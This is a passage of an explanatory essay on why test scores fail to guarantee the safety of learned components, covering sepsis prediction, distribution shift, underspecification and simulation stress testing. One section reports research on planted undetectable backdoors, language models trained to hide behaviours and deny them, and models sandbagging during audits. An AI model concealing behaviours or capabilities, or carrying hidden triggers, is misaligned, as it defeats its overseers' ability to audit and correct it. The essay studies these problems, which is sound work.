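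Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. On the toxic comments, one raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. All the groups appeared in the training data, so the method could give more weight to whichever was doing worst. At the new hospital, all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

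In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital records software, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

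Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that in this test the model had an AUC of 0.63 and caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and that 12 percent of its alerts were correct. It therefore missed about 1,800 of roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis. The meta-analysis, which pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients, found a similar AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic itself reported.

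Differences between patients account for only part of the gap. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic and the hospital therefore tested the model against different definitions of sepsis onset. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input can improve a test score without giving them earlier warning.

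Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

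| Health system | AUC | Risk score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old one had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The study also supported Epic's own AUCs for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. Better labels and local tuning seem to have helped a great deal, but the study can't separate their effects because no site ran the model untuned.

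A result from one hospital is weak evidence about another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Adjusting for differences in sepsis rates would not have solved this. About 4.1 percent of the visits analysed at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 1.8 percent at MetroHealth. Adjusting Michigan's results for the lower rate predicts that 6 percent of flagged visits at MetroHealth would involve sepsis, but the actual figure was 20 percent. The adjustment assumes that the model separates patients with sepsis from those without it equally well at both hospitals. It didn't, partly because each hospital had its own tuned copy. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict at specialised hospitals, where patients are more complex and more often fall ill after admission.

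Even the 60 percent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42 percent of the total.

A warning system can also change the conditions in which it operates. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so they thought this effect was small. They still advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. This advice remains relevant because, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

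### What an average hides

An average can hide a serious weakness even when the test set includes the relevant condition. A group that makes up a share s of the test set and has an error rate e adds only s × e to the overall error rate. If ten of 10,000 test images show a wheelchair user and a component gets all ten wrong, its accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

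*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy. It misclassified 34.5 percent of women with darker skin and 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score. The paper also cites a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found.

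Recent systems show the same pattern. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on a Chinese dataset. One detector averaged 88.65 percent accuracy, but its accuracy ranged from 97.37 percent on military stories to 75 percent on science. Two others had nearly the same average, 91.58 and 91.63 percent, but scored 86.96 and 89.66 percent on their weakest subjects. Someone choosing between those two by average accuracy would have little reason to prefer the one that does better on its weakest subject.

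The usual score also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that misidentifying a can on the road is a much smaller mistake for a self-driving car than misidentifying a pedestrian. They argue that even a test set matched to the conditions of use will give too little weight to rare, severe failures, because it weights each kind of example by how common it is. The arithmetic of failure rates still holds, but their criticism means that a developer needs a separate limit for each kind of harm, and the rarest kinds need the most data.

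Reporting results by group is an improvement, and Burnell and colleagues recommend it, along with publishing the result for every test example. But small groups are hard to test. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of use, random sampling would need about 300,000 examples to supply the 300 that can support a 1 percent limit on that group's error rate, so testers will usually have to look for them deliberately. Burnell and colleagues warn that small groups can also produce misleading differences by chance. Testers can break down results only by features that someone has labeled.

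### When the old score predicts the new one

The strongest evidence in favour of test sets comes from comparing many models. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored them both on data like their training data and on data from changed conditions. The two scores were often very closely related. A straight line relating them explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the new scores for a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4 percent for satellite images from later years. When a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed, its two scores still fell on the same line.

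This gives developers a good reason to keep using test sets to choose between models, since the model with the better old score will usually do better in the new conditions too. But accuracy still drops. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points. Fitting such a line requires testing a set of models on data from the new conditions, so a developer cannot know the line until somebody has collected that data.

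A reliable linear relation between accuracy in the old and new conditions does not ensure that a very low failure rate stays low. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which uses the bell curve to stretch the regions near 0 and 100 percent, because the relation is closer to a straight line on that scale. They used a simplified mathematical model to show why a line can appear. In the model, each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ. The line then has a slope of about α/γ. In their simulation the slope was 0.7. With that slope, a component that fails on 1 percent of inputs in the old conditions fails on about 5 percent in the new ones. One that fails once in a billion inputs would fail about 13 times in a million, or 13,000 times as often. This calculation extends a simple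 model far beyond any measured data, but it shows that almost all of the safety margin can be lost even when the two accuracies are almost perfectly correlated.

For some shifts, accuracy on the test set and accuracy under the new conditions do not follow a line. Among models that scored 95 percent on tumour slides from familiar hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent. The relation was also weak when they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. A line explained 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model under test, so the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the model chooses the shift.

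Models that score higher on the original test data sometimes perform worse under new conditions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real datasets. They warn that in such cases, researchers who select models by their original scores will discard the ones that perform best under the new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to reverse the usual positive relation between the two scores. Both conditions seem plausible in medical records, where labels are often uncertain and models can pick up many incidental details.

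A partial remedy is to measure how often different models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the test data, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a hospital could estimate a model's accuracy from its own unlabelled slides before relying on it. The hospital would still have to judge whether the linear relationship holds for its data, and it does not hold for the tumour slides.

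## Why can passing every test leave a serious failure undiscovered?

A component can also fail in the conditions its developers tested. Suppose the airport, camera and weather all match the test data, and TaxiNet gets all 10,000 test images right. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, whatever image the camera takes there, but the testers have checked only 10,000 of the possible images.

For any finite list of tests, some function passes them all and fails on every other input. A driving program could store 10,000 test images with their correct answers, look up each new image, and steer hard left whenever it finds no match. It would score as well on those images as a flawless program. The score therefore supports a claim about other inputs only if the testers add an assumption that rules such functions out.

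Random sampling rules out many of them. If the testers draw fresh images from actual use, the lookup program will fail almost at once. But a component that fails only in a rare situation, such as when a maintenance truck stands beside the centreline, may still pass, as the zero-failure bound allows.

To rule out rare failures, testers need to know something about how the component behaves between tested inputs. Engineers can often get this from physics. For example, a sound bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30. With a learned component, success on a hard case doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should make of a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur.

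### How many tests would cover every input?

One useful assumption is that the output changes slowly as the inputs change. Suppose a component has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and engineers can prove that its output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any one input. If the output in a test is a margin m away from the safety limit, then no input within a distance

r = m / L

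of the tested one can cross the limit. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 5, r is 0.1. A test at 0.1 then covers the range from 0 to 0.2, a test at 0.3 covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on, so five tests cover one input. To cover every combination of d inputs, the testers need

(1 / 2r)^d = 5^d

tests. A component with five inputs needs 5⁵ = 3,125, which a computer can run in moments. Ten inputs need about 9.8 million, and twenty need 95 trillion, or three years of testing at a million tests a second. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 5⁷⁸⁴ tests, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. No computer could ever run that many.

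The number of tests also depends heavily on L. If the output can change twice as fast, r halves and the number of tests grows by a factor of 2^d, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the image. Burden notes that machine-learning researchers know this exponential growth well from training, where they call it the curse of dimensionality, and that it affects evaluation in the same way.

Testers need far fewer queries if they know, or correctly guess, what form a failure will take. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical inputs, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that could request predictions but not look inside the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote for these kinds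 of flaw found all 24.

The flaws were simple. Some reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump at a certain age or blood pressure. Others lowered the predicted risk for patients who met two or three conditions, a group that always included at least 6 percent of the patients. There are only 2,600 ways to choose two or three inputs out of 25. A flaw that depended on ten inputs at once would be much harder to find, because there are 3.3 million ways to choose ten and very few patients might meet all ten conditions. Of the language model's 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60 percent failed the check they had set in advance. Most of these described jumps that were real but small, but 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the risk model.

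### Most images never occur

The figure of 10⁵⁴⁸ overstates the difficulty because it treats every combination of pixel values as equally relevant. Nearly all of those combinations look like television static, and no aircraft camera will ever record them. If every realistic image of a taxiway depended on five quantities, such as the aircraft's position, its heading and the time of day, 3,125 well-chosen images might be enough. But that would be enough only if the component's output changed slowly with those quantities, and a slight turn of the aircraft changes many pixels at once.

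A simulator does build its images from a list of quantities like this, so engineers can in principle cover everything it can produce. Real images also depend on puddles, tyre marks, dirt on the lens and objects on the grass, and nobody has a complete list. An exact description of all realistic images would have to include rules for what a runway or a pedestrian looks like, and developers usually choose a learned component because they can't write those rules down. They could train another network to recognise realistic images, but it would also be a learned component with untested gaps.

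In practice, engineers settle for much coarser coverage. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) describe a measure that checks which combinations of labels, such as weather and lighting, a test set includes. With 20 labels of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values from different labels, and a single image covers 190 of those pairs. A test set can therefore include every pair without being very large. It may still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, and one image of rain at night doesn't show how the component handles all other such images.

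Sahu and Carlan also say that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for learned components. Whatever definition engineers adopt, many inputs will remain untested, with no guarantee of how the system will behave on them.

### How far a passed test reaches

Adversarial examples suggest that a passed test may cover only inputs very close to the one tested. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed very slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the component give a wrong answer. Researchers first reported them in 2013, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe them as widespread in classifiers.

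Julian and colleagues made a taxiing network fail with changes of 2.8 percent of the brightness range, so a safe radius of 0.1 around every image would be far too large for that network. With a radius of 0.028, the testers would need 18 values per pixel instead of five.

Such changes are rare among all the possible small changes to an image, so random noise will seldom produce one. They may add almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use, but they matter if somebody might attack the system or if the requirement covers every small disturbance.

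### Equal scores from different models

The lookup program is artificial, but ordinary training also produces models that get equal test scores and behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data.

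"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates the problem with a standard model of epidemics. An infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so the number of infections at first grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.25 with D = 20 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a rate of 0.2 a day, but 48 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5 percent in the second. A forecaster who fits the model to early data can get either answer, depending on the value of D at which the fitting program starts its search.

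To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. All 50 had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use conditions chosen as likely to cause failure. Some degraded the test photographs, for instance by pixelating them, and one used new photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

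| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test set, with most scoring between roughly 15 and 25 percent on the pixelated images. A model's ordinary score didn't reliably predict its score on degraded images, and neither did its score on a different type of damage. A larger network first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate throughout, but its copies' scores also varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

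These tests used the most severe level of degradation, and none of the ResNet-50s recognised pixelated photographs well. The differences were also much smaller for brightness and unusual settings. But two ResNet-50s with nearly the same score also gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs in the standard test. A test score doesn't show whether another copy of the model would make the same mistakes.

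Miller and colleagues found that models' scores on old and new test data often lie on a straight line, which is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, and across a wide range the better model usually stays better. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy on the old data, so those scores were little help in predicting which model would do better on new data.

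Medical models showed a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only random starting values. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied noticeably on some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

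A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version it will use. If the developer retrains the network, earlier results for a particular camera may no longer apply, even if the overall score stays the same.

### Looking inside the model

All of this evidence comes from giving a model inputs and observing its outputs, which researchers call black-box testing. Auditors who can also examine the network's weights and internal activity, as NSF suggested, might find a fault without trying an input that triggers it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper, says that examining a model's internals can often reveal deliberately planted flaws that black-box tests miss.

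Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant failures that no feasible amount of querying will find. They also proved that for some kinds of network, even full access to the weights doesn't help. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that flaws planted only through the labels of training examples can't be hidden this well. A defender with the weights and enough labelled examples of inputs that trigger the flaw can work out the triggering condition, but those examples may be hard to obtain.

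In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether internal access helps in practice. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model by questioning it, sometimes with an extra tool, and then making ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

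With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the group easiest to audit, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 percent. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with internal tools than with conversation alone.

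Internal tools made a large difference in individual cases. Some of the models were biased against regulating AI, and the auditor found this bias in one of them in only one of 16 conversations. It succeeded in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool detected activity related to AI governance, and the auditor then asked about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

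This is limited evidence about internal access in general. The auditor sometimes had the relevant evidence from a tool and failed to use it, so the results partly measure the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this to matter less as auditors improve. They also warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise by themselves. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, the experiment can't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model without one. Such false accusations occurred in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where a human team with access to internals had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

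The advantage of black-box tools may also be specific to language models, which can describe themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of models with planted clinical biases succeeded more often when the model readily stated its bias (the correlation was 0.79). *Pando* (2026) reports that questioning a model works at least as well as any internal method when the model explains itself truthfully. Nobody can ask TaxiNet why it misjudged a position, so internal tools could be more useful there than they were in *AuditBench*.

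They would still have to overcome a limitation of most of the internal tools in that experiment, which recorded the network's activity while it processed 50 general-purpose prompts. This is still pointwise evaluation, so a flaw that becomes active only in a rare situation may leave no trace in the network's response to those prompts. To rule out a failure throughout a region of inputs, engineers need a proof based on the network's weights.

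## Can test conditions be generated to be pessimistic enough?

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still test it much harder than a random sample would, by building a simulator and searching it for conditions in which the system fails. NSF wanted such conditions to be both realistic and pessimistic, but it is hard to satisfy both requirements. Conditions taken from everyday use are realistic but produce few failures, while an unrestricted search will find failures under conditions that could never occur.

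Most stress testing in simulation follows the same loop:

1. Engineers describe the environment with a list of parameters, such as the weather, the time of day and the movements of other vehicles.
2. The simulator runs the system under one setting of those parameters.
3. A program scores how close the run came to a failure.
4. A search algorithm uses the scores to choose the next setting, and the loop repeats until the testers have the failures they want or run out of time.

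A graded score, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, makes the search much faster than guessing. If the aircraft pass 200 metres apart under one group of settings and 2 kilometres apart under another, the algorithm can try more settings like the first, which came closer to a collision. If the program recorded only passes and failures, the algorithm would have nothing to guide it until it happened to hit a failure. Testers of language models search over prompts instead of physical parameters in much the same way.

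### Searching for the most likely failure

In a traffic simulator, a search can almost always make the car crash, for example by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

At each time step, an ordinary simulator draws a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's control input, from a known probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of all the disturbances gives the probability of the whole run. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the disturbances and collects a reward. Over a run of T steps, the reward is

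log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T + R  if the system fails

log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T − d  if it does not

where P₁ to P_T are the probabilities of the chosen disturbances, R is a fixed bonus and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so of two runs that both end in failure, the more probable one earns more. If R is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a likelier way to cause it.

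The program can choose the seeds that start the simulator's random-number generator, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the system or the simulator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can replay them to return to a promising moment and then try a different continuation. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the same idea to self-driving cars, and Julian and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to steer their taxiing network off the centreline.

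Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100.

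Several of these near-collisions had a similar cause. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude. In one case, the pilot of what was now the lower aircraft then followed an instruction to climb, and the system changed the instruction too late. A designer can act on a finding like this, and the researchers passed their results to the ACAS X developers. For the other 82 situations, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

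A variant of the method compares two versions of a system. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards the search when the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. Developers could also use it after retraining a learned component, to find cases that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right.

All of these searches need many runs, which take a lot of computation in a simulator that draws realistic camera images. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find failures in a simplified simulator. They then train a neural network to adapt each failure to a detailed simulator, using the original failure as a single worked example. They also ran adaptive stress testing on DriveSim, a detailed simulator from NVIDIA. The method helps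 with failures that both simulators can produce, but a simplified simulator without camera images will not show a camera misreading a wet road.

### Making rare failures common

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen. Engineers can estimate this with importance sampling. They make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in use, then correct for the difference by weighting each run by its probability in use divided by its probability in the simulator. The same kind of weight is used to adjust a test result for a new mix of inputs.

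This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs. In n plain runs, engineers expect n/1,000,000 failures, and chance makes that count vary by roughly its square root. To bring this variation down to 10 percent of the count, they need about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million plain runs.

Now suppose they change the sampling so that 1 percent of runs fail, and each failing run is exactly 10,000 times as likely in the simulator as in use. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0001. Collecting 100 failures takes only 10,000 runs, and the estimate comes out at

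(100 / 10,000) × 0.0001 = 0.000001

which is the right answer with a ten-thousandth of the work. (The 10 percent is one standard error. Halving it would take four times as many runs under either method.)

The example assumes that the engineers already know how to make every kind of failure more common. Suppose half of the real failures are of a second type, with a probability of 5 in 10 million, and the changed sampling accidentally makes this type rarer, at 1 in 10 million. There is a 99.9 percent chance that none appears in 10,000 runs. The engineers then report about half the true failure rate, and the small spread in their results gives them no reason to doubt it. In the remaining 0.1 percent of cases, a single failure of the second type, with a weight of 5, raises the estimate to about 500 times the true rate. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions of the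 test, but the engineers run it only once.

Long runs make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 50 steps has a ratio of either 0.5 or 1.5, the weights can range from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 600 million, and a handful of runs can dominate the estimate. It therefore helps to change only the few steps that matter.

Feng, Sun and colleagues built such a method for cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used records of ordinary driving to train simulated vehicles in which hostile manoeuvres to make against the car under test, and when. Since almost all driving is uneventful, they cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added the simulated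 traffic. They reported that this estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would, without biasing the result.

If a speed-up of that size applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the distance would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But "without bias" means the estimate matches what the model of ordinary traffic would give after a very long run. If real drivers do something that has zero probability in the model, the opponents will not do it. The method varies what other vehicles do, so it also provides little evidence about failures caused by glare or faded lane markings.

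### Scenes from generative models

Newer simulators can produce such scenes because they use neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate what the car's sensors would receive. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the British company Wayve, describes a model that generates video for several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

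These models make the first step of the loop much more varied, since an engineer no longer has to design every object by hand. But they don't supply the probabilities that the other methods need. A model that can draw a convincing elephant can't reliably estimate how often elephants stand in the road, so engineers can investigate a simulated crash with one but can't include it in a failure rate. The generator is also a learned component. If it draws wet asphalt slightly wrong, the car may fail in the simulator but not on the road, or the other way round.

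### The worst case within stated limits

Engineers often don't know how common each condition will be, but they can give a range. They can then calculate the highest failure rate that any mix of conditions within those ranges would produce.

TaxiNet misjudged the aircraft's heading in 8.75 percent of bright images and 46.13 percent of dark ones. If an airport can promise that at most 40 percent of taxiing will happen in the dark, the worst error rate within that promise is

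0.6 × 8.75 + 0.4 × 46.13 ≈ 23.7 percent

This result holds without a forecast of next year's weather, but only if the two error rates stay the same at the new airport and the operator does not exceed 40 percent.

The worst case depends on how the engineers define the set of possible shifts. Suppose they allow for any group of cases that makes up at least a tenth of the test data, and a component fails on 100 of 10,000 test images. The worst group of 1,000 images contains all 100 failures, so its error rate is 10 percent. Every component with a 1 percent average error rate gets this same result, so the engineers learn nothing from it beyond the average. If groups can be as small as 1 percent of the data, the error rate in the worst group is 100 percent.

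The calculation becomes informative when the engineers limit the groups to those that a real change could produce, such as a particular kind of weather, camera or hospital. To do this, they need to know which changes are possible. Reweighting existing test results also can't account for a condition that the test data lacks. The engineers can add simulated examples of that condition, but the answer then depends on the simulator.

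### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Results for ACAS X show how much a search result can differ from a failure rate. Lee and colleagues' search found near-collisions in 18 percent of its starting situations. When other researchers ran about 6 million ordinary simulations with the same traffic model, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017 percent. The search result is about a thousand times higher because it is the share of starting situations from which a search can reach a failure, so it would be wrong to report it as a risk to passengers.

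The ordinary rate also depends on which encounters the researchers simulate. Lee and colleagues give figures for three sets:

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | Near-collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based model) | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

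The rate for ACAS X is more than 100 times higher in SA01 than in LLCEM, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of encounters used to calculate it. The comparison between the systems depends less on that mix, since ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets.

A search can also concentrate on the wrong failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing a self-driving car. Developers can sample situations at the rate they occur on the road, or divide driving into types of situation and test each type deliberately. Most of the industry prefers deliberate tests because they reach dangerous situations sooner. Zhao and colleagues show that either method can be better, depending on where the fault lies.

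In their simplest model, the car has one fault, and the developers remove it completely if a test reveals it. Suppose they can afford 10,000 tests, either at random or as 100 tests for each of 100 types of situation. The following figures apply the model to two invented faults:

| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving in which the situation occurs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
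| Chance of failure when it occurs | 5% | 0.1% |
| Failures per million situations driven | 5 | 200 |
| Chance that random tests find the fault | 5% | 86% |
| Chance that deliberate tests find the fault | 99% | 10% |

The deliberate tests almost always find the fault in the rare situation and usually miss the one that causes 40 times as many failures. A developer who counted only the faults found would not notice the missed one. Zhao and colleagues stress that the number of faults fixed matters less than how often each would have caused a failure. Severity also matters, since a rare fault that kills people may be worse than a common one that causes minor damage.

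The assumption that repairs are perfect is also optimistic for a learned component, because retraining has side effects. The University of Virginia's project in NSF's programme plans to improve the driving software after each search so that the failures don't recur. The developers would have to repeat the search on every new version.

Zhao and colleagues say that deliberate testing has no sound rule for when to stop. The usual coverage measures depend on arbitrary choices. For example, dividing a car's speed into steps of 10 km/h gives half as many cases as steps of 5 km/h, and nothing in the road environment determines which is right. Even complete coverage of the chosen cases would not reveal the remaining risk. Calculating that risk requires the failure probability within each type of situation, weighted by how often the type occurs. Within each type, testers must also sample concrete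 situations as they occur on the road or correct for the difference, as in importance sampling. Zhao and colleagues would stop testing when the remaining risk is low enough for the people who have to accept it. Showing that the risk is very low again requires a huge number of tests or strong evidence from other sources.

### Impossible scenes and missing hazards

A test that is both realistic and pessimistic needs conditions that could occur, a simulator that responds as the world would, and a search free enough to reach dangerous combinations of conditions. Tighter limits on the search exclude impossible scenes but may also exclude real hazards.

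Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found may be unrealistic. In a number of them, the pilot flew against the system's instruction for several seconds before obeying it. This was possible because simulated pilots continued on a randomly chosen course until they responded, which real pilots don't normally do. In another case, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. The researchers considered this combination very unlikely in practice, yet their traffic model gave it a probability density 12 times that of the altitude-crossing example, although the comparison is rough because the two runs had different starting points and lengths. A search for the most likely failure relies on the model's probabilities, so if the model overestimates how likely an event is, the search will favor failures that involve it.

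Impossible scenes waste reviewers' time. Training on them may also make the system worse at ordinary tasks, for instance by teaching a car to brake for things that never happen. Experts can at least review each failure and reject the impossible ones. *Science of Safe AI* criticises research on image classifiers for often studying artificial pixel changes instead of rain or fog. NSF's call excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so a pessimistic environment in its sense is hostile but doesn't include an attacker.

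Nobody can review a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Lee and colleagues name errors in the aircraft's surveillance data as one reason near-collisions can't be eliminated. But the sensors in their simulator were free of noise, so no search in it, however long, could have found a near-collision caused by a wrong position reading. They acknowledged this simplification and suggested adding sensor errors later. Most omissions are harder to spot, because the engineers who write the parameter list leave out whatever they haven't thought of.

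If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, the search algorithm may be poor, or the search may have omitted a relevant parameter. Engineers can check the algorithm by planting a known fault and seeing whether the search finds it, but they can't plant a fault that depends on a condition they have never considered.

### How closely does the simulator match the road?

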